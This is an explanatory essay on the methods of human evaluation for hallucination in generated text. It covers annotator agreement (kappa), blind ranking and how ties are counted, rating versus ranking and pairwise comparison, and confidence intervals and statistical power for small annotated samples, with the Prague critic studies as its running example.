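The low agreement on minor hallucinations is more surprising, because annotators can check a name against the data. But a wrong letter is easy to overlook, and an annotator who notices it still has to choose a flag. One person might treat a misspelt name as a disfluency, or a badly garbled name as a major hallucination. If another annotator calls the same error a minor hallucination, the two disagree on both flags. Disfluency probably has the lowest agreement because annotators have to decide for themselves how awkward a sentence must be before they flag it.

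None of these values is precise. Repetitions are so rare that the kappa of 0.48 could depend on three outputs. Kappa would be 0.48 if each annotator flagged two outputs and they had one in common. It would be 1 if they flagged the same two, and −0.03 if they had none in common.

The 60 outputs are also far from independent. They come from six systems given the same ten inputs, and the critics often left the baseline's text unchanged. Over the whole test set, 27 to 68% of a critic's outputs were identical to the baseline's, depending on the critic. At those rates, about 21 of the 50 critic outputs in the check would be copies. A single disagreement between two annotators about whether a sentence is hard to read may therefore be counted three or four times.

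A larger study gives an idea of how much uncertainty this leaves. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether each of 300 answers contained false claims. The answers came from three language models, which had each answered the same 100 questions. Kappa was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88, obtained by resampling the questions 1,000 times and keeping the three answers to each question together. For the 99 answers to questions about common misconceptions, kappa was 0.69, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.82.

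Those 99 answers belong to 33 questions, while the Prague check has ten inputs, so the Prague intervals are probably almost twice as wide. The difference in agreement between omissions and disfluencies is too large to be explained by the small sample, but major hallucinations and repetitions could easily swap ranks in another sample. Only two of the five annotators took part in the check, and the other three may have agreed more or less closely.

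For their 2025 study, Lango and Dušek report only an average kappa of 0.83 across all questions. The five values from 2023 average 0.46, so agreement seems to have improved, perhaps because the newer systems' texts were easier to judge. But agreement on one question could still have been very low. If the annotators had agreed perfectly on the other four, a kappa of 0.14 on that question would still give an average of 0.83. Disfluency is the most likely question to have a low kappa, and without its value readers can't tell whether the disfluency rates of 19, 20 and 22% are meaningful.

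Lango and Dušek also don't state how many outputs had two annotators, or how they handled questions where nobody found an error. If both annotators answer "no" every time, expected agreement is 100% and kappa is zero divided by zero. The annotators found no hallucinations in the rule-based programs' outputs, so kappa would be undefined for those outputs on two of the five questions.

### From split votes to near-perfect agreement

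Having five people annotate each output makes it easier to see which cases divide them. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, collected such judgements for SHROOM, a competition for programs that detect hallucinations. Paid online annotators judged whether each of 4,000 outputs (translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions) contained only information that a reference text supported. They split three to two on about 30% of the outputs.

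Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people disagree about what counts. In one example, the annotators had to decide whether "cigarette" means only a tobacco cigarette or can refer to anything smokable. But carelessness could also produce disagreement. If every output had a clear answer and five annotators each independently got 22% of them wrong, they would still split three to two on about 30% of the outputs.

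To check for careless work, Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 answers from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could think of a reason for each. This is some evidence that the annotators really disagreed, although someone looking for a reason will usually find one. The organisers had also chosen many of the outputs to cover a range of quality, so ordinary text may contain fewer borderline cases.

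In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had three people check each of more than 10,000 news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions written by the language model Llama-2-13B. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators checked answers that language models had based on retrieved documents. To find more hallucinations, the researchers picked the answers that overlapped least with ones written by people.

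Two other studies found much higher agreement. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, two native speakers per language compared texts with edited versions containing planted hallucinations. For *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked 17 language models' answers to 827 questions in Arabic. The table gives Fleiss' kappa in the first four rows and Cohen's kappa in the last two.

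| Texts | What annotators compared them with | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | The article | 0.39 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | The documents | 0.46 |
| Replies in a conversation | A sentence with background knowledge | 0.50 |
| Restaurant descriptions | A short list of attributes | 0.55 |
| Edited answers and summaries | The unedited version | 0.83 |
| Short answers in Arabic | A verified answer | 0.94–0.98 |

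Kappa depends on how common the errors are, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the difference between 0.39 and 0.94 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Why some studies reach 0.9

Annotators agree more when they know exactly what to compare. The verified answers to the Arabic questions average 3.4 words, and the researchers told the language models to answer briefly, so annotators often only have to check whether two names or dates match. Someone checking a news summary has to search the article for support and then decide whether a paraphrase strays too far from it. In *Halluverse-M^3*, the annotators saw the original and the edited version together, so they hardly had to search.

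A verified answer can settle difficult cases too. One question in Arabic asks when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model answered "In the year 1945", and the annotators labelled this a hallucination because it leaves the wrong university uncorrected. Without the verified answer, one annotator might have checked only the year and accepted the model's answer.

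Agreement can also be high because the hard cases were removed beforehand. When choosing Arabic questions for *HalluScore* (2026), Alansari and Luqman excluded any that were ambiguous, asked for an opinion, or had conflicting answers in reliable sources. They also left out law because the right answer often depends on the country. This makes sense for a test of language models, since a question without a settled answer can't be used to judge whether a model is wrong. But people often ask ambiguous questions, and annotators would probably agree less about the answers to those.

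Written rules help annotators agree on borderline cases. The rules in *HalluScore* don't count "I don't know" as a hallucination, but they do count an answer with a phrase such as "many people believe". Annotators may find the second rule strange but can still apply it consistently.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif et al., 2026) also gives such rules for another set of Arabic questions. For example, an Islamic calendar date counts as correct if it refers to the same event as the expected Western date. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's general type and 0.80 for its specific type, so agreement fell as the categories became finer. These values may be somewhat high because the reviewers saw the experts' annotations, as in HalOmi.

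The two sets of rules conflict over answers that are right on the main point but wrong on a detail. *HalluScore* has annotators label such an answer as not hallucinated and record the wrong detail separately, while Bekhouche and colleagues have them label the whole answer as hallucinated. Agreement was above 0.9 under both sets of rules, so high agreement can show that a rule is clear but not that it is right. Alansari and colleagues combined the two datasets as training data for one competition task, so the participants' programs had to learn from labels that follow conflicting rules.

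Agreement may differ between studies because the annotators, languages and texts all differ. The Prague check is small, but it avoids this problem. The same two people judged the same 60 texts, and kappa still ranged from 0.88 to 0.07 depending on the question. This is good evidence that agreement depends heavily on the question, and that a researcher can't call a group of annotators reliable without naming what they judged.

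### What 64 evaluations report

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. In most of them, annotators judged texts against their source, but in seven they used outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what they used. Five evaluations did not define hallucination. Another explained its positive label with the words "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this".

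Annotators chose a category, such as yes or no, in 28 evaluations, used a rating scale in 14, marked spans in 12, and compared pairs of texts in five. Agreement figures from such different tasks are hard to compare, even when researchers publish them.

According to the survey's text, 27 of the 64 evaluations report no agreement figure. Of the other 37, Schmidtová and colleagues class agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. But two charts in the same paper, one of them broken down by conference, each show only 20 evaluations without an agreement metric. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though seven evaluations may have named a metric without giving a result. The share without an agreement figure is 42% by the text, or 31% if the charts count the same thing.

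Other counts in the survey are also slightly inconsistent. For example, the number of evaluations that don't identify their annotators is 12 in the text and 14 in a chart. One team member read each paper, two later rechecked all the entries, and nobody measured agreement. The exact counts may be off by a few, but that wouldn't change the overall findings.

Only two evaluations report low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers leave out low figures, possibly because they expect reviewers to hold them against the paper. If so, published kappas overstate how well annotators usually agree.

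The survey also checked for ten key details, and only eight papers provide them all:

- the definition of hallucination and the type of annotation
- the number of annotators, who they were, what skills they needed and what they earned
- the guidelines and the software interface
- the agreement and any measures to ensure quality

The 2023 Prague study reports about six of the ten items on this list. It leaves out pay, the interface, guidelines beyond the short glosses, and quality measures other than agreement. But Lango and Dušek published a kappa for every question, including one of only 0.07, which is more useful than the average they reported two years later.

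### Bad questions or ambiguous texts

Low agreement can mean that the annotation scheme has vague definitions or overlapping categories, or that the annotators had too little training. It can also mean that a text has more than one reasonable interpretation, and a better scheme would not remove that disagreement. Schmidtová and colleagues emphasise the second possibility and ask reviewers not to reject a paper for low agreement if its authors took proper care. Huidrom and colleagues, who repeated earlier annotations, instead thought that more precise instructions and training would have reduced the variation.

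Discussing the disputed outputs often shows which of these explanations applies, which a kappa score can't do. In the basketball reports, for example, most of the disputed errors turned out to be real ones that someone had overlooked or marked differently. If two annotators find that they were applying different rules, the guidelines need another example. There is a good case for calling the text ambiguous only if they agree on the rule and still judge the text differently.

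Disagreement about minor hallucinations in the Prague scheme is more likely to come from oversights or confusion about which flag to use than from ambiguity. The causes of disagreement about disfluency are harder to identify, because readers differ in what they find awkward. Lango and Dušek would have to ask about grammar and readability separately to find out how much of this disagreement is a matter of taste.

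How researchers should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If the annotation scheme is at fault, they should repair it and annotate again, since a majority vote on a confusing question doesn't make the label's meaning clearer. If the texts are ambiguous, they should keep every annotator's answer. SHROOM used the majority vote as the correct label, but also scored how closely a program's confidence matched the share of annotators who saw a hallucination.

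This second score is useful because a three-to-two vote would have gone the other way if one person had voted differently. The best programs in the competition misclassified 15 to 19% of the outputs. A program that judged every clear case correctly and guessed on the disputed 30% would misclassify about 15%.

Disagreement about individual outputs matters less when researchers only want to compare systems, because average scores can stay stable despite it. In the Prague study, the same annotator presumably judged all six outputs for an input, since the ranking required it, so a strict annotator was strict with every system. Expertise doesn't remove disagreement, since doctors also disagree about errors in medical texts.

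### Pilots, examples and datasheets

In a pilot, annotators try the scheme on a small sample before the main annotation starts. CH-Wang and colleagues had 17 annotators complete 50 annotations for each kind of text, looked for common mistakes and revised the guidelines. Three people then annotated each text again under the new guidelines, and agreement was still only 0.39 to 0.55. They give no agreement figure for the pilot, so it is unclear how much the revision helped. Seven of the 64 evaluations in the survey mention a pilot.

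Examples are even rarer, with only six evaluations including them in their published guidelines, although they cost almost nothing to write. For the Prague questions, a single page could answer most of the doubts:

- Is a misspelt name a minor hallucination, a disfluency or both?
- Does "the San Antonio native" repeat the birthplace?
- Should an annotator flag a grammatical sentence that is tiring to read?

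Researchers should then measure agreement on new outputs, because annotators who have just discussed a set of texts will agree about them whether or not the guidelines have improved.

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, meant to make studies easier to judge and repeat. Its questions, most of them multiple choice, cover the systems, how many outputs the researchers selected and how, the annotators, the experimental design, and research ethics. Researchers must complete the section on definitions separately for every quality they measure, so Lango and Dušek would have had to fill it in five times for the error flags and once for the ranking.

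Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet once the design is final but before the experiment starts, and publishing it as a preregistration. This makes it harder for researchers to quietly drop a question that annotators couldn't agree on. Others can also use the datasheet to repeat the experiment under the same conditions. Belz and Thomson admit that completing it takes time, especially on the first attempt. Only one of the 64 evaluations in the survey included a completed datasheet.

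A form also achieves little if nobody checks it. In the survey, 47 evaluations came from conferences or journals whose submission checklist asks for the full instructions to annotators, but 14 of those 47 evaluations provided no guidelines.

Researchers can improve how they report agreement, without a form or more annotation, by publishing for each question how many outputs both annotators flagged, how many only one flagged, and how many neither flagged. With each annotator's total as well, readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa and alpha, and see whether a kappa of 0.48 depends on three outputs or thirty.

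## Ranking outputs without knowing which system wrote them

A system can drop fewer facts than its rival and still write worse sentences, so counting each kind of error doesn't show which outputs annotators prefer overall. In 2023, Lango and Dušek measured this preference by having annotators rank the six outputs for each input after answering the five questions. They report each system's average rank over all 100 inputs, where lower is better.

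### From one ranking to an average

The annotators ranked the outputs in shuffled order, without knowing which system wrote each one, and could give ties. The researchers then restored the system names and averaged each system's ranks. A system that comes first on one input, fourth on another, and ties for second and third place on a third, which counts as 2.5, has an average rank of (1 + 4 + 2.5) / 3 = 2.5. If six systems are equally good, each should average about 3.5.

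The annotators ranked outputs that they had just checked for errors. This probably made them more careful, but it also means that the ranking isn't independent of the errors they flagged. An annotator who has just flagged an invented river is unlikely to forget it when ranking, while an ordinary reader without the data might never notice it.

### What blinding and shuffling prevent

Blinding keeps annotators from favouring a system because of its name, whether they mean to or not. Shuffling the outputs each time keeps them from learning that, say, the third output always comes from the new system. It also keeps position from consistently hurting the same system, since the first output may set the standard for the rest and a tired annotator may read the last one less carefully.

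Random shuffling balances the order only roughly. Over 100 inputs, each of the six systems should come first about 17 times, but 12 or 22 times would not be unusual. In the lecture slides *Human Evaluation*, Reiter suggests using a Latin square to balance which texts each annotator sees. A Latin square can also balance the order by putting every system in every position equally often.

Researchers can also bias a study by looking at the results too early, for example by stopping as soon as their own system is ahead. The annotation tool *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) shows the current ranking of systems only if the researcher asks for it.

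These precautions don't help if annotators can recognise a system from its writing. Rule-based programs like those in the 2025 study by Lango and Dušek repeat the same sentence patterns, so an expert could probably tell them from a prompted language model after a few examples. In the 2023 study, style was less of a clue because all six systems were versions of the same BART model and the critics typically changed only a few words.

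However, duplicates among the 2023 outputs were a different clue to which system wrote them. The critics often left the baseline's text unchanged, so on average about two of the five would have matched it exactly. An annotator who knew how the critics worked could guess that a text appearing three times was the baseline's. Researchers can avoid this by showing identical outputs only once and giving the same rank to every system that produced them, which also leaves annotators less to read.

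At least some annotators probably knew which system wrote the outputs, since the acknowledgements suggest that two of the five were the paper's authors. That would be normal for a small in-house study, but authors may favour the result they hope for.

Annotators who can't tell which system wrote an output may still know that the study is about hallucinations. They might then penalise hallucinations more than other readers would, and so favour the critics. Researchers could at least check the blinding by asking annotators, after each ranking, to guess which output came from the new system. If the guesses are no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have affected the result.

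### How to count ties

Because so many outputs were identical, the 2023 annotators needed ties. But a tie doesn't determine which number each output should get. Suppose that outputs A and B tie for best, C, D and E tie for the next place, and F is last. There are two common ways to number them:

| Output | Places they occupy | Mid-rank | Competition rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2 | 1.5 each | 1 each |
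| C, D and E | 3, 4, 5 | 4 each | 3 each |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum for all six | 21 | 21 | 17 |

A mid-rank is the average of the places that tied outputs occupy. Competition ranks give each tied output the best of those places, as when two winners both get gold and nobody gets silver.

Competition ranks reward a system for tying. Two systems that write identical texts for every input both average 1, while two equally good systems that take turns winning both average 1.5. Mid-ranks give 1.5 in both cases, which seems fairer.

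Lango and Dušek don't say which method they used, but the published averages make mid-ranks much more likely:

3.61 + 3.38 + 3.43 + 3.54 + 3.53 + 3.54 = 21.03

Mid-ranks for six outputs sum to 21 regardless of ties. With competition ranks, each tied pair lowers the sum by 1. On a typical input, the baseline's text and two critic outputs are identical, and these three tied pairs alone would lower the sum to about 18. A ranking without ties would also sum to 21, but annotators who could declare a tie are very unlikely to have ranked identical texts differently.

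Rounding can explain the extra 0.03 only if all six averages were rounded up by the maximum of 0.005. That would happen about 3% of the time, because averages of 100 mid-ranks are always multiples of 0.005. One or two mistakes in the annotators' forms would also explain the excess, and would make no practical difference.

Mid-ranks also have a simple interpretation. An output's mid-rank is 1, plus the number of outputs that beat it, plus half the number that tie with it. If we count a tie as half a win, we can therefore turn an average rank among *k* systems into a share of comparisons won:

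share won = (*k* − average rank) / (*k* − 1)

The best critic, with an average rank of 3.38, won 52.4% of its comparisons with the other five systems, and the baseline, with 3.61, won 47.8%. This advantage is small, and with 100 inputs it could be due to chance.

The gap between these two systems grew with the number of facts in the input, from 0.23 places overall to 0.33 for inputs with at least three facts and 0.53 for those with at least five. This is probably because a critic has more opportunities to change something in longer texts, so there are fewer ties.

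### What an average rank leaves out

A rank doesn't show how much better one output is than the next. First and second place may go to a perfect sentence and one with a missing comma, or to a bad sentence and an incomprehensible one. The number of places between two outputs doesn't show this either, because it depends on how many other outputs fall between them. Average ranks from different studies aren't comparable, since an average of 2 is good among six systems but mediocre among three.

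Annotators also have to decide how much each kind of fault matters. Lango and Dušek's published description asks only for an order from best to worst. The table shows how two invented annotators might rank the six sentences about the A-Rosa Luna from the first section, one caring mainly about facts and the other about style:

| Output | Facts first | Style first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 1 | 1 |
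| States the length twice | 2 | 5 |
| "length are 125.8 metres" | 3 | 6 |
| "MTU Friedrichsburger" | 4 | 3 |
| Leaves out the engine | 5 | 4 |
| Adds the river | 6 | 2 |

These annotators could agree on every error flag and still disagree about whether to rank the output with the invented river second or last. Lango and Dušek report agreement on the five questions but not on the ranking, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

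In the 2023 results, systems with fewer hallucinations did not always rank better. The flags in the table are the sum of all five error rates, and the last column gives the share of outputs in the whole test set that the critic changed.

| System | Average rank | Major hallucinations | Flags per 100 outputs | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.61 | 40% | 115 | – |
| Critic: random wrong words | 3.38 | 30% | 92 | 66% |
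| Critic: random words and whole sentences | 3.43 | 29% | 96 | 73% |
| Critic: general model's guesses | 3.54 | 29% | 94 | 73% |
| Critic: baseline's own guesses | 3.53 | 37% | 113 | 49% |
| Critic: whole texts by the baseline | 3.54 | 37% | 108 | 32% |

The critic trained on a general model's guesses had the lowest rate of minor hallucinations and tied for the lowest rate of major ones. But its average rank was 3.54, the same as that of a critic that hardly reduced hallucinations. The critic trained on random wrong words had the best average rank. It had slightly more hallucinations than the first critic, but the fewest omissions and repetitions of any critic.

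A critic should tie with the baseline wherever it leaves the baseline's text unchanged, so its whole advantage must come from the outputs it changed. Assuming that the 100 inputs resemble the rest of the test set, the best-ranked critic gained about 0.35 places per changed output, while the critic with the fewest hallucinations gained only about 0.10.

Perhaps its changes removed wrong facts but made the sentences worse in ways that the five questions don't cover. The difference may also be noise. Either way, the annotators don't seem to have ranked outputs by hallucinations alone, which somewhat eases any worry that they knew the purpose of the study. Lango and Dušek had flags and ranks for the same outputs, so they could have investigated further, for example by counting how often annotators ranked a clumsy but accurate text above a fluent one with an invented fact.

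### Ranking compared with rating

Instead of ranking outputs, annotators can rate each one on a scale, such as from 1 to 7. Ratings show how good each output is and how much two outputs differ in quality, but annotators use scales differently, and one may give a 5 to an output that another would give a 6. Rankings avoid this problem because they only record the order.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested rating and ranking on summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four by different systems and one by a person. Annotators judged coherence in one task and repetitiveness in the other. For each task, some annotators rated the summaries on a seven-point scale and others ranked the five summaries of an article, without ties.

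Steen and Markert divided the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three people judged all the summaries in a block, and nobody worked on more than one block, so each task had 60 annotators and 1,500 judgements. They were native English speakers from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants.

| Task | Method | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
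| Coherence | Rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking nearly doubled annotators' agreement about coherence but lowered their agreement about repetition. Most of the ratings for repetition were 7, meaning that the summary had none. Annotators who had to rank five summaries without repetition could only order them arbitrarily, and some told the researchers that this made the task difficult. Allowing ties might have solved much of the problem. Only 4 to 8% of the Prague outputs had repetitions, so a yes/no flag is clearly a better way to measure repetition in them than a ranking.

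Split-half reliability measures whether a study would produce the same system scores if someone repeated it. Steen and Markert randomly divided the judgements into two halves with no annotators or articles in common, calculated the five systems' scores in each, and correlated them. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the correlations. The correlation can be high even when annotators often disagree about individual summaries, because each system's score in one half is the average of about 150 judgements, and many of the disagreements cancel out.

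These high values don't apply to the Prague ranking. Steen and Markert's systems differed greatly, with average coherence ranks from 1.73 to 4.11, and large differences are easy to reproduce. The Prague averages, from five annotators, lie between 3.38 and 3.61. Steen and Markert also simulated how the number of annotators affects significance tests, which matters for such small differences.

Ranking and rating put the systems in largely the same order. The order was identical for repetition, and for coherence the only difference was that the human summaries and one system's summaries, which had close scores, switched places. Ranking was more efficient than rating at reaching a stable result for coherence. For repetition it was less efficient at first but caught up as annotation increased.

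The alpha values for ranking and rating are not fully comparable, since a strict annotator and a lenient one can give different ratings and still prefer the same summary. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison, though with Chinese paintings instead of texts. The same 15 experts rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings by each expert's ratings and again by each expert's comparisons, then measured how well the experts' rankings matched on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

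The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, which would favour the comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues report that the comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of each. The comparisons couldn't show whether a painting was good by the experts' own standards, so Zhao and colleagues judged that from the ratings of paintings on which the experts agreed.

### Two translations side by side

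With long texts, annotators may find it hard to keep five or six outputs in mind, so researchers often show only two. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways for professional translators to judge news translations: marking errors in one translation at a time using MQM, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. When choosing, they could rate one translation better or much better, or both about the same.

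The texts were 377 passages translated from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German. For each language pair, Song and colleagues selected five pairs of systems that an automatic metric couldn't reliably tell apart. For any given passage, the same three translators used all three methods. To compare agreement, the researchers reduced every judgement to "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". For MQM, a tie means both translations have the same error score.

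| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Ranking, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement was slightly higher with side-by-side ranking than with separate MQM, but not by enough to matter much. Agreement improved substantially only with side-by-side MQM for German. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes it clearer what the decision depends on, whereas annotators who only choose a winner must weigh accuracy and style in their heads.

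Side-by-side ranking had the most ties. Some of the tied translations may really have been equally good, since the systems were close in quality. Separate marking can also produce false differences when an annotator notices a mistake in one translation and overlooks the same mistake in the other. But annotators ranking side by side don't have to look for errors, so they may choose "about the same" too quickly.

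For one pair of German systems, annotators apparently chose a tie in 116 of 312 side-by-side rankings (37%). One of these systems came out narrowly ahead in the ranking, but the other scored better under both versions of MQM. For each of the other nine pairs, all three methods gave the same winner. Song and colleagues estimate that ranking costs about a third less than MQM, so it seems a good choice for someone who needs to know which system is better but not why.

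Annotators also marked errors more consistently when they saw the translations together. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same mistake, annotators marked it in both translations 27% of the time with separate MQM and 68% of the time with side-by-side MQM. For German, the share rose from 45% to 79%. This suggests that ranking outputs can also make error marking more consistent. The Prague annotators had to compare all six outputs for an input, so they had a good opportunity to flag a shared error in each one.

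Some of this improvement probably has causes other than side-by-side annotation, because consistency also rose between systems that annotators had not seen side by side, from 27 to 47% for Chinese and from 46 to 64% for German. The separate annotations were made in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so the translators had another year of experience and had seen the same texts before.

### Fives, extremes and pairs

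The organisers of WMT, the annual translation competition, used relative ranking for several years from 2007. Annotators typically ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, and the organisers split each ranking of five into ten pairwise comparisons. If an annotator ranks C first, A and D tied next, then B, then E, the result is nine wins and one tie.

When every annotator ranks all the systems, this conversion adds little, since the average mid-rank already contains the share of wins. But a competition often has more systems than an annotator can rank at once. A system that happens to be ranked against four weak competitors will then get better ranks than it deserves, and the separate pairwise results make it possible to correct for this.

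Best-worst scaling saves effort by asking only for the best and the worst output. A common score is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

so a system that annotators chose as best 9 times and worst 3 times in 20 appearances has a score of 0.3. With four outputs, these two choices settle five of the six pairs, and leave open only which of the middle two is better. With six outputs, they settle nine of 15. Steen and Markert found best-worst scaling in 6 of 58 summarisation papers from 2017 to 2019, compared with 32 that used rating scales. It would have suited the Prague outputs badly, because two or three identical texts may all be the best.

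Annotators can also compare just two outputs at a time, and researchers can then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The model gives each system a strength *p*, and the probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, and B beats C in two of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results, and the model predicts that A would beat C six times out of seven, even if nobody has compared them. Researchers therefore don't need to compare every pair equally often. The prediction assumes that one number can describe each system. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at the same rate, the model gives all three the same strength and doesn't capture the cycle.

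The basic model does not allow for ties. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), which compares recommendation algorithms, counts a tie as half a win for each side, as mid-ranks do. Zhao and colleagues instead used an extended model with a separate probability for ties. Some researchers discard undecided cases. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), nine raters made 300 choices between short anonymous excerpts from 13 sources, and could skip a pair if undecided. Skips did not affect the scores, which came from Elo, a chess rating system that updates both sides' scores after each comparison.

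How researchers count ties can greatly affect the result. If system A beats system B 6 times, loses twice and ties 12 times, it wins 60% of the comparisons when ties count as half a win, and 75% when ties are discarded. The 75% figure makes A look clearly better, although annotators saw no difference in most comparisons.

### Methods in use in 2026

Pairwise choices are now the standard way to rank chatbots by human preference. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes leaderboards that collect votes between two models' answers to the same prompt and commonly fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. On Arena, one such leaderboard, users write the prompts and can vote for either answer, a tie or "both bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties as half a win each and leaves out the "both bad" votes. This is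 reasonable for ranking, but it discards the only votes that directly show that neither answer was acceptable.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation, in which annotators see several translations of the same text at once, as one of the year's largest changes. Under the procedure in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators mark minor and major errors in each translation, then score it from 0 to 100% in steps of 5. Written descriptions explain the scores. For example, a translation scored 85% or more needs little or no proofreading, and one scored between 45 and 60% is usable only after substantial revision.

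Scores of 95, 90 and 40 give the same order as ranks of 1, 2 and 3, but they also show that the third translation is far behind. Annotators can still differ in how strictly they score, though the descriptions should reduce these differences. The method works on a large scale. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the 2026 evaluation produced 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems, with 561,481 marked errors. WMT also uses these human judgements as the standard for testing automatic metrics.

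Reiter is more sceptical about asking people for overall judgements. He prefers ranking to rating, but considers neither very good for texts by language models that write almost as well as people. He usually has annotators mark specific errors, which costs more but is more meaningful. This is sound advice for finding factual errors, but marking errors can't show which text readers prefer. A ranking could have shown, for example, whether the annotators in the 2025 Prague study preferred the rule-based programs' texts to Llama's.

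For a study of that size, ranking all the outputs together, with ties allowed, is still practical. Six outputs of one or two sentences fit on a screen, and each ranking provides 15 pairwise comparisons. Researchers should publish the wins, ties and losses for every pair of systems along with the average ranks, because readers can't tell from the 2023 averages alone how often the best critic beat the baseline or how much of its lead came from beating the other critics.

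## What a hundred annotated examples can show

In the 2023 Prague study, annotators found major hallucinations in 40 of the baseline's 100 outputs and in 30 of the 100 from the best-ranked critic. Another 100 inputs would have given different numbers, and the critic might not have kept its lead. Lango and Dušek tested their automatic scores for statistical significance but not the human annotations, so the intervals and tests below for the Prague studies are new calculations from the published rates and ranks. Calculations from the individual annotations could be better.

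Samples of about a hundred texts are normal. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues found that 69% of the rating-scale experiments they examined from a large 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer.

### The range around a percentage

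A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed one reasonably well. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, which here means the rate over the whole test set. For a share *p* of *n* outputs, the Wilson interval runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

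where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, major hallucinations (2023) | 40 of 100 | 31–50% |
| Best-ranked critic, major hallucinations (2023) | 30 of 100 | 22–40% |
| Llama 3.3, disfluencies (2025) | 22 of 100 | 15–31% |
| Rule-based programs, disfluencies (2025) | 19 of 100 | 13–28% |
| Rule-based programs, major hallucinations (2025) | 0 of 100 | 0–3.7% |

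Many researchers use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which assumes a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models whose true success rate they knew. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals did so close to 95% of the time. The two formulas give nearly the same interval for 40 in 100. For 0 in 100, the simple formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, but 100 outputs cannot show that a system never hallucinates.

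All these intervals assume that the inputs are a random sample and that errors on different inputs are independent. Independence is doubtful for WebNLG because many inputs share a relation, and a system that can't express "power type" may fail on every input that contains it. Such shared failures would make the true uncertainty somewhat larger than the intervals suggest. The intervals also assume that every flag is correct, although two annotators agreed only moderately well about major hallucinations.

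### Forty against thirty

The intervals for the baseline and the critic overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the systems differ. For that we need to test the difference itself. If the two sets of outputs were separate samples, we would divide the difference by its standard error, using the average rate of 35%:

*z* = 0.10 / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 1.48

This gives a p-value of about 0.14, so two systems with the same true rate would differ by ten or more outputs in about one study in seven. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The 95% interval for the reduction goes from −3 to 23 percentage points, so the critic's true rate could be slightly higher than the baseline's or less than half of it.

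A p-value of 0.14 is not evidence that the critic is useless. A study of this size would probably miss an improvement of ten points even if it were real. The probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and here it is only about 32%. Researchers often aim for 80%, which would require 356 outputs per system. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

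| True rates of the two systems | Outputs per system for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40% and 35% | 1,471 |
| 40% and 30% | 356 |
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 40% and 10% | 32 |

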